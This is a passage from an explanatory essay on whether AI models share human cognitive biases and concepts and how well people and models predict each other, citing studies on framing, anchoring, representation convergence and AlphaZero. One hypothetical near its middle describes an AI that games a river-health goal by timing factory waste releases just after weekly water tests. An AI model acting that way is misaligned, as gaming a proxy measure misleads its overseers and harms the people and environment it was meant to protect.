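The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had trained on the results of psychology experiments to predict people's behavior. The biases therefore seem to come from training the model to be a good chatbot.

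This result can be reconciled with that of Itzhak and colleagues because the two experiments made different comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues replaced one set of instructions with another, whereas Cheung and colleagues compared a model with and without chatbot training. Chatbot training may bring out a bias whose direction depends on what the model learned earlier.

Omission bias is easy to confuse with a preference about the outcome. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by asking about each situation twice. In one situation, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. One version asks whether you would have your friend do it, and the other says that your friend is about to do it and asks whether you would stop them. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who opposes the killing should answer "no" and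 then "yes". Someone who answers "no" both times favours inaction whether or not the deer is killed.

Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of 218 scenarios, depending on the model. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 11% with 70 billion. The scenarios were unusually hard, because Lee and colleagues had kept only those on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these and 17% on a random sample. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias but was still inconsistent, answering "yes" to both versions in 23% of scenarios.

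Some of the lean towards "no" has little to do with morality. People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models instead leaned towards "no", even where "no" meant agreement. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the cause in ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million calls. In an ordinary yes/no question, the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's place in the list of options are linked. Huang varied them separately and measured the effect of each on a scale from −1 to 1.

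A yes/no test can exaggerate a bias in one model and miss one in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91, but all of it came from a preference for the word "no" (−0.70) and for the option printed last (−0.21). GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the usual test, at −0.08, but it had a hidden tendency to endorse whatever the question proposed (+0.42), which more reasoning reduced to +0.22. Answers in the models' own words were more trustworthy. They matched a separate set of graded ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

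### Six biases, with and without reasoning

Large surveys of cognitive bias in models often count how many answers fit the human pattern. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which covers 45 models, reports a share of 17.8% to 57.3%. But this count doesn't distinguish a model without a bias from one with the opposite bias.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, measured direction as well as size. The material came from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, who had built 30,000 tests of 30 biases. Kraishan selected 30 vignettes, or short scenarios, with five for each of six biases. Each vignette has a control version and a treatment version that adds something meant to be irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number. The model answers by choosing from 7 or 11 numbered options, and its bias score is

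*s* = *k*(treatment mean − control mean) / (*n* − 1)

The two means are the average option numbers chosen in the two versions, and *n* is the number of options. The value of *k* is 1 if people shift upwards and −1 if they shift downwards, so a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. For example, if a model's average choice moves from option 4 in the control version to option 6 in the treatment version on an 11-point scale, its score is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 if people also move upwards and −0.2 if they move downwards.

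Kraishan tested seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model received each version of a vignette ten times per setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

| Bias | Usual pattern in people | Mean score | Finding in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 | Human direction, statistically reliable |
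| Framing | People take more risks when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains | −0.336 | Reversed, statistically reliable |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.586 | Opposite direction in all seven models, but not reliable |
| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | Opposite direction in all seven models, but not reliable |
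| Escalation of commitment | People put more into a failing plan because of what they have already put in | −0.070 | Opposite direction in all seven models, but not reliable |
| Availability | Things that come to mind easily seem more common | −0.035 | No consistent effect |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. The largest average score, for loss aversion, isn't statistically reliable (95% interval −0.914 to +0.031) because it rests on five vignettes that gave very different results. Testing more models on the same vignettes can't solve this, since a vignette's oddities may affect every model in the same way.

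The negative scores may not all be errors. Kraishan treats any shift as a response to something irrelevant, but also suggests that someone who maximised the average payoff would get a negative score for loss aversion. If that is right, the two versions of those vignettes differ in a way that matters to the choice, and the models may have been reasoning correctly. The framing result is harder to explain as correct reasoning, because a gain frame and a loss frame describe the same outcomes. Kraishan speculates that training models to sound rational pushed their scores below zero, but the experiment didn't test this.

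Many psychologists think that slow deliberation helps people override quick, biased intuitions. Kraishan found no reliable sign that reasoning traces do the same for AI models, which would bring their scores closer to zero. Reasoning models scored slightly further from zero than their non-reasoning counterparts in all four families, but the average difference of 0.031 could easily be due to chance. Scores also did not reliably approach zero as models wrote more.

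The reasoning traces varied less in length than Kraishan had planned. The settings allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude averaged only 620 at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote more than 1,000 even when Kraishan asked for none. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reasoning that runs to many thousands of tokens. Jhang cites conflicting results from other studies. In two, reasoning models were less prone to anchoring, but in a third, stronger GPT models still showed anchoring when they reasoned step by step.

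### Warnings can backfire

Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

General warnings against bias have a mixed record. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on older models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5). The warnings greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option in a list. But they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgment biases made up of base-rate neglect, anchoring, the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing because of money already spent) and status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are). Accuracy here means giving the same answer as in the control version, so the warnings may have changed answers that were fine without them.

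Changing the models' internal activity worked better. Huang and colleagues identified patterns of activity associated with each group of biases and subtracted them while the model was running, which cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. But in Qwen2.5, suppressing the judgment biases also lowered scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.

### Newer models and unfamiliar problems

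Kraishan's models were well behind the best available models when the results came out in October 2026. Jhang's experiments, from October and November, included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models solved problems like the disease test almost perfectly when the figures were set out clearly, so they showed almost no base-rate neglect.

To test for anchoring, Jhang showed each model a high or low number, said it came from a random-number generator, and asked for an unrelated quantity. The resulting index is 0 if the number had no effect and 1 if estimates moved in full proportion to it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored close to 0, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored about 0.95. But the questions had factual answers, which GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini often had stored. Kraishan's anchoring vignettes asked how much of something to allocate or expect. A model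 has no stored answer to such questions, so anchoring could well persist there.

The models showed the reverse of hindsight bias, which is people's tendency to overstate how predictable something was once they learn how it turned out. Jhang told the models the outcome, asked them to set it aside and had them estimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. All three gave slightly lower probabilities than when they hadn't been told. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates rose by 3.9 percentage points, so the instruction may have made it overcorrect.

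The error in the Linda problem has become less common too. Jhang cites an experiment in which GPT-5's judgments broke the rule 18.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for people. But good results on well-known problems can mislead. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev, a system that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev was right all 500 times on a classic version of the problem, but wrong all 500 times on a version with a different person, job and activist group, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 more scenarios, it was wrong 54% of the time.

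Jev's results resemble what Binz and Schulz saw in GPT-3 when they altered famous problems, and they show why a correct answer to the original problem is weak evidence that a bias has gone. Jev isn't a chatbot, though, and other models may do better on new versions.

Anchoring shifted Jev's judgments in the same direction as people's, but much less. In an earlier experiment, legal professionals recommended sentences for a shoplifter that were 2.53 months longer after they rolled a total of 9 with dice than after they rolled a 3. When Imperatrice and colleagues showed Jev the same totals before a shoplifting case, its sentences were 0.30 months longer after the 9. The order of the options affected Jev more. In a choice between two safety programmes, it picked the one that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when that programme was listed second and 65.6% of the time when it was listed first.

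### Correcting for the wrong mistakes

Someone who expects an AI to make the same errors as people may correct for errors it doesn't make. For example, a manager who knows that people take more risks when a problem is presented as a loss might ask an AI to make its advice on such problems more cautious. If the AI has the reversed framing effect that Kraishan measured, its advice was already too cautious, and the correction makes it worse. The reversal also complicates proposals to build human biases into AI on purpose, because training on human text doesn't reliably produce them.

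We also can't safely assume that an AI will be rational. If an irrelevant number or the order of a list changes its answers, they are inconsistent, whichever direction they shift. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training text. The right answer to a famous puzzle may be one of those patterns, so a model that gives it isn't necessarily better at the decisions people ask it to help with.

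It makes more sense to test a particular model on the kind of decision at hand. A user can describe a choice once in terms of possible gains and once in terms of possible losses, or reverse the options, and see whether the advice changes. A change reveals a problem even when nobody knows the right answer, although consistent advice can still be wrong. It also helps to ask for a recommendation in the model's own words instead of a yes or no.

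## Do people and AI systems form the same concepts?

People and AI systems share many broad concepts but often disagree about the finer distinctions within them. A concept here is a way of grouping things that supports further conclusions. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird, for example, can guess that it lays eggs. Two thinkers could share biases without sharing concepts, and vice versa, so bias tests can't establish whether people and AI systems form the same concepts.

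Alignment depends on the answer because an instruction works as intended only if both sides share the concept it refers to. Suppose a city asks an AI to keep a river healthy, but the AI's closest concept is "river that passes the weekly water test". The two concepts apply to the same rivers as long as the test is a good guide to health. But if the AI also controls when factories release their waste, it could schedule the releases for just after each test and still count the river as healthy.

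### Alien or natural?

Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in item 33 of his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He thought that even if people could read the numbers inside GPT-3, they probably couldn't translate what they found into human thoughts.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads many kinds of learner to the same summaries of it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room who wants to know how it will affect them needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. Almost everything else about the molecules is lost in noise along the way. If *X* is the full state of the air, *Y* is something far away and *f*(*X*) is the short summary, then

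P(*Y* | *X*) ≈ P(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

The full state predicts *Y* hardly any better than the summary does. Any learner with limited memory, whether a person, a neural network or an alien, therefore has a reason to keep the summary and drop the rest. Wentworth thinks many everyday concepts, such as trees and cars, are summaries of this kind.

If Wentworth is right, researchers should find recognizable concepts even in a network that learned nothing from people, and they might be able to aim an AI's goals at one of those concepts. If Yudkowsky is right, they should mostly find patterns with no human counterpart. The AI would then link an instruction to whichever pattern happened to fit the training examples, as with the river.

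The features that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as those for Texas, fit Wentworth's prediction. But they are weak evidence for it, because Claude learned from human writing and could have got its concepts from people instead of from the world.

By 2024 the disagreement had narrowed. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons in an AI. He expected human and AI concepts to differ more when they are tied to action, and most when they depend on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand", because an AI may have nothing like human effort. Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use this concept as people do, but thought it might still need a concept of what *people* find easy in order to predict them, and an instruction could refer to that concept.

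Yudkowsky also puts human values and willingness to accept correction in this group. If he is right, the concepts that matter most for alignment are among the least likely to be shared. (An AI could also have a concept without caring about it, which is a problem of motives.)

### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows. On this view, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will learn to represent that world.

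A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. Each network has its own axes, so researchers can't directly compare positions between networks. They can instead compare which items each network places close together. To compare an image network with a text network, they use captioned pictures, giving the pictures to the image network and the captions to the text network.

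Suppose two systems each arrange eight items. System A groups animals by biological family, while system B groups them by whether people keep them at home. Both systems arrange the vehicles the same way.

| Item | Nearest item in A | Nearest item in B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Cat | No |
| Wolf | Dog | Lion | No |
| Cat | Lion | Dog | No |
| Lion | Cat | Wolf | No |
| Car | Bus | Bus | Yes |
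| Bus | Car | Car | Yes |
| Rowing boat | Ferry | Ferry | Yes |
| Ferry | Rowing boat | Rowing boat | Yes |

The nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two systems have in common. If *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the sets of the *k* items closest to item *i* in the two systems, and there are *n* items in total, then

overlap = average over all *i* of (number of items in both *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ) / *k*

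With one neighbour per item (*k* = 1), the overlap is 4/8, or 0.5. Two unrelated systems would average *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 1/7, or about 0.14. Correcting for chance, as with Cohen's kappa for the two doctors, gives (0.5 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14), or about 0.42.

With three neighbours per item, however, the overlap is a perfect 1, because in both systems each animal's three nearest neighbours are the other three animals, and each vehicle's are the other three vehicles. A test with *k* = 3 therefore shows only that both systems separate animals from vehicles, and does not reveal their disagreement about dogs and wolves.

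Huh and colleagues compared language and image models on captioned images from Wikipedia by counting how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the models shared. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with image models. In a separate comparison of 78 image models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike. But the highest overlap between a language model and an image model was only 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

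They suggest three reasons for networks to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better able to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also show mathematically how an image network and a text network could end up with the same representation. Some networks learn to place two things close together if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

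similarity of *a* and *b* ≈ log [ P(*a* and *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ] + a constant

For example, suppose thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of scenes and occur together in 0.5%. By chance, they would occur together in only 0.01% of scenes, so they occur together 50 times as often as expected. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, that ratio will be the same in the pictures and the descriptions, and a network trained on the pictures will learn the same similarities as one trained on the descriptions.

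Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. They expect agreement to be limited by the information the two kinds of data share.

### How much do the networks share?

Several papers in 2026 tested the hypothesis with different measures and reached different conclusions about how much of it is true. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is that larger networks describe each item with more numbers, which makes chance resemblances more likely. Another is that larger networks have more layers, or stages of processing. Researchers usually compare every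 layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and the best of 1,000 comparisons tends to be higher than the best of 10 by chance alone.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted only the similarity above what shuffled data would usually produce. On a global measure, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which items they place close together, but not in the overall layout or the exact distances.

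*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that the shared structure extends further. For each network, the researchers linked all the items in a tree with the shortest possible total length. They then compared pairs of networks by counting the links their trees had in common. In all 204 pairs of image and language models, the trees shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size.

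Agreement about distances was much weaker. You et al. gave a shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks. When a 10% difference left a link with 39% of its credit, scores for neighbours and trees fell to 39% and 35% of their original levels. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell below 6%.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think these studies reached different conclusions because they tested different kinds of agreement. They also found weaknesses in both. A shortest tree always connects each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those two trees shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour measure with *k* = 1.

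Shi and colleagues object to the way Gröger and colleagues correct for choosing the best pair of layers. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). But when they compared fixed layers instead of picking the best match, the trend stayed positive after correction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging on the same overall layout.

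*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the nearest-neighbour evidence. The original test used 1,024 captioned images. In such a small collection, two networks may choose the same neighbour for a car simply because there are few other cars. In a larger one, an image network can choose a car photographed from the same angle while a language model chooses a caption about the same make of car, so their choices can differ even though both are sensible.

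When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they raised the number of neighbours in proportion, to 1% of the collection. They concluded that image and language models share only a coarse structure, like the two systems in the table that agree about animals and vehicles.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer together and harder to tell apart. That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because two language models or two image models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections. Models of each kind make fine distinctions consistently, but those distinctions differ between language and image models. Longer captions helped, but the benefit levelled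 off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap either.

Further evidence points to a coarse structure. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports that agreement is strongest at an intermediate, fairly coarse scale, and that very close and very distant items add little to it. Ten main directions of variation capture most of the agreement.

Even strong agreement wouldn't prove that networks have found the true structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of it may reflect spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions can expose coincidence, but not a pattern that pictures and captions share because of how people use the internet. If people mostly post photographs of dogs in parks, both networks will place dogs too close to parks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that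 networks share a structure of meaning but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

### Agreement with people

Networks could agree with one another and still differ from people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the idea that brains share the representation on which networks are supposedly converging as a separate assumption. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often try to make AI think like people. This effort, rather than the structure of the world, could push networks towards human concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

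Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them. They also got roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs. This favours Wentworth's view, at least for a concept tied closely to the physical world.

Human concepts of objects are harder for AI systems to match. In *AI's vision problem*, Robbins, a psychologist who studies vision, gives the example of a hairless Sphynx cat, which many vision systems would mistake for an elephant because they rely on surface texture. A system that relied on shape might confuse it with a tiger, which is a more human mistake. Robbins blames narrow training, since a network trained only to label pictures can do so without learning that cats are more like dogs than like elephants.

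Psychologists often measure such relationships with an odd-one-out test. They show someone three pictures, such as a mug, a glass and a bowl, and ask which one doesn't belong. Choosing the bowl means that the person sees the mug and the glass as the most similar pair. From many such choices, researchers can map how similar people find different objects and compare the map with a network's. A network that guessed at random would match a person's choice a third of the time.

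*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, used judgments like these to test vision networks and to change them. People organize objects at several levels, from breeds of dog up to living and non-living things, and the networks didn't capture all of these levels. The researchers trained one network to imitate human judgments, then used it to adjust others. The adjusted networks matched people better and coped better with unfamiliar images, so the original mismatch came partly from training.

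No single map can fully capture how people judge similarity, because they group things differently for different purposes. Robbins notes that people group a mug with the glasses when filling a cupboard, but with anything of the right size when packing a box.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison for language models. It draws on data from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s in which people rated how well items fit a category. People consider a robin a very typical bird, for example, and a bat a poor example of one. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

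For each of more than 40 language models, the researchers used a standard algorithm to sort words into as many groups as people use, based on the numbers the model uses to represent each word. They compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018 trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size.

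Models did much worse within categories. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close the models placed each one to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings of how typical each item was. Most correlations were below 0.2, though BERT again did better than most, at 0.38. The models' representations thus included something like the category of birds, but gave little indication that a robin is a better example than a penguin.

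The models may still have this knowledge, because the distance between two words is only one place where it might be stored. A model might give very human answers if asked which birds are typical. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The strongest models of late 2026 could be different.

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do, because the models' groups scored better on a measure that rewards compact groups. This argument is less convincing because the sorting algorithm is designed to find groups that are compact in the model's own space. It would be surprising if human categories scored better on that measure.

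### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The systems discussed so far learned from human text or from pictures that people took, so their concepts may be copies of ours. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test because it became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. This is good evidence for natural abstractions, at least in a small domain with fixed rules. But the researchers were looking for concepts they already knew, so this method could not reveal any other concepts the network had.

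In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had rejected.

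They then looked for a direction in the network's internal space that separated the good continuation from the bad ones. If *z*⁺ is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity at one point in the good continuation, and *z*⁻ is the corresponding list for a bad one, they wanted a list of weights *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step they compared. (The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.) They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Many lists of weights might satisfy these conditions, so they chose one with as few non-zero weights as possible. Each list was a candidate concept. Other positions that satisfied the same conditions became examples of it.

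Most candidates would have been useless, perhaps because they applied only to a single position, so the researchers kept only those that passed two tests.

1. **Could another AI learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on examples of the concept. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. To count as teachable, a concept had to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
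2. **Was it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in the network's activity, using either human grandmasters' games or AlphaZero's own. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. The researchers then worked with four top grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers didn't tell them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

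| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they chose AlphaZero's move 25% of the time at first and 47% of the time later. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn move made this apparent waste of time worthwhile by weakening Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out better, whereas without the pawn move White would have been lost.

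Every move in this plan makes sense to a strong player, and sacrificing a queen is an old idea. The unfamiliar part is the connection between this position and the others that AlphaZero's network groups with it. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the connection in words but admit they may not have captured it fully. The grandmasters learned from examples, though no one could name the concept.

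The evidence of learning is promising but limited. Four grandmasters solved about 50 puzzles before the lesson and about 50 after it, and the study had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games. The grandmasters may therefore have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters already search for unusual ideas.

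The teachability test removed nearly all the candidates before any person saw them, so the experiment doesn't measure what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Some of the discarded candidates were probably noise, but others may have been real concepts that are hard to teach. The student was also an earlier AlphaZero with the same kind of network, so the test could have kept concepts that suit AlphaZero better than a human brain. The grandmasters' results on the remaining concepts show that people can probably learn some new machine concepts, but not that they can learn all of them, and the results concern a game that people invented.

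### Can a concept be beyond translation?

Koepke and colleagues cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk, because its world is so different from ours. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense, which counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim.

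People who believe in such schemes usually say that each one organizes the world differently or fits experience in its own way. Davidson replies that organizing requires several separate things. To say that someone arranges the same things differently, we have to be able to pick out those things in both schemes, and then we can already translate a good deal.

Davidson thinks that saying a scheme fits experience adds nothing to saying it is true. An alien scheme would then be a set of largely true sentences that we can't translate. But we explain what makes a foreign sentence true by giving its meaning in our own language. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that we can't understand what truth in a language is without the idea of translation.

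He adds that we can begin to interpret someone only by assuming that they are mostly right about their surroundings. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar two-masted boat. The friend may have misjudged the position of a mast, or may use the word "yawl" differently. We can ask which it is only because we agree about boats, masts and the sea.

This argument requires a large background of agreement, but it allows translation to fail for a few concepts. Davidson resisted calling such cases different conceptual schemes, because he saw no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. That distinction matters less to someone giving instructions. If an AI's idea of a healthy river differs from the city's, the result is just as bad whether the AI has a different concept or a false belief about rivers.

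The argument also applies less directly to a network's internal activity than to a speaker. A pattern of activity in AlphaZero isn't a sentence that anyone asserts, so Davidson's account of truth doesn't guarantee that people can put it into words.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson ties reality too closely to what we can understand. Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could talk with us about most everyday things, but they couldn't understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which would still be true. We might likewise be able to translate most of what a more capable mind said but miss some of its most important concepts.

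## Can people and AI systems predict and understand each other?

People and AI systems can predict each other in many familiar situations, but both make systematic mistakes. People tend to assume that skills that occur together in a person also occur together in an AI. Language models, at least those from 2024, overestimated how rationally people choose. A good explanation could correct either mistake, but models' explanations of their own answers are only partly reliable, as are the new tools that translate their internal activity into words.

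### From one answer to the next

If a colleague can explain a difficult point of tax law, we can reasonably assume that she can also add up a restaurant bill. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make such inferences about language models and whether the inferences are right.

In their survey, each person read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including academic subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. In a pilot, most random pairs of questions led no one to revise their estimate, which makes sense because a correct answer about a TV sitcom doesn't show whether a model can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small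 model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 examples.

People revised their estimates in fairly regular ways. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one pair that didn't, BERT correctly distinguished them 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

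Some of the inferences failed badly. Meta's Llama-2 70B worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong. The model also calculated a quantity in economics correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. In MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, Rambachan says that language models don't show "patterns of expertise like people would".

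A more capable model can therefore be less useful in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. After a few trials, a user correctly concludes that the first model can do only arithmetic and uses it just for that. The user then sees the second model solve some hard calculus problems, assumes it can do any mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model gets a third of its problems wrong, while the first gets all of the problems it is given right.

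To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored people's expectations of eight of them. If *b* is the probability a person gives to the model being right, the score for a question is *b* when the model is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. A larger *α* puts more weight on being doubtful about wrong answers. It suits someone who loses *α* by relying on a wrong answer for every 1 gained from a right one, and who should therefore use the model only when

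*b* ≥ *α* / (1 + *α*)

With *α* = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with *α* = 99 it is 99%. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have received, so 1 is a perfect score.

| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
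| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so a score of 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right. For Alpaca, a much weaker model, the figure is about 61%. Dividing by the highest possible total also means that GPT-4 gets almost no credit at this threshold for making fewer mistakes in the first place. It may matter more that people would have been too trusting of every model's wrong answers. (These beliefs are BERT's estimates, based on the survey.)

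The models are also old, and people have since had more than two years to get used to AI. Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to change with experience and recommended repeating the survey over time.

### Mistakes nobody is looking for

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that safeguards against human error depend on knowing how people fail. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, make more of them when tired, and often admit when they don't know something. According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model's errors are spread more evenly across subjects, and its wrong answers are worded as confidently as its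 right ones. A business might test a model's understanding of what makes a product profitable, but would probably not think to test its understanding of what money is.

Some of the errors that Schneier and Sanders describe as seemingly random have a regular cause. GPT-4, for example, had trouble counting 29 letters but not 30, because 30 is the more common number in text. Whether an error is random or regular affects which safeguards will work. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. This helps if the errors vary between attempts, but not if the model keeps making the same one, as Jev did 500 times out of 500 on an altered Linda problem.

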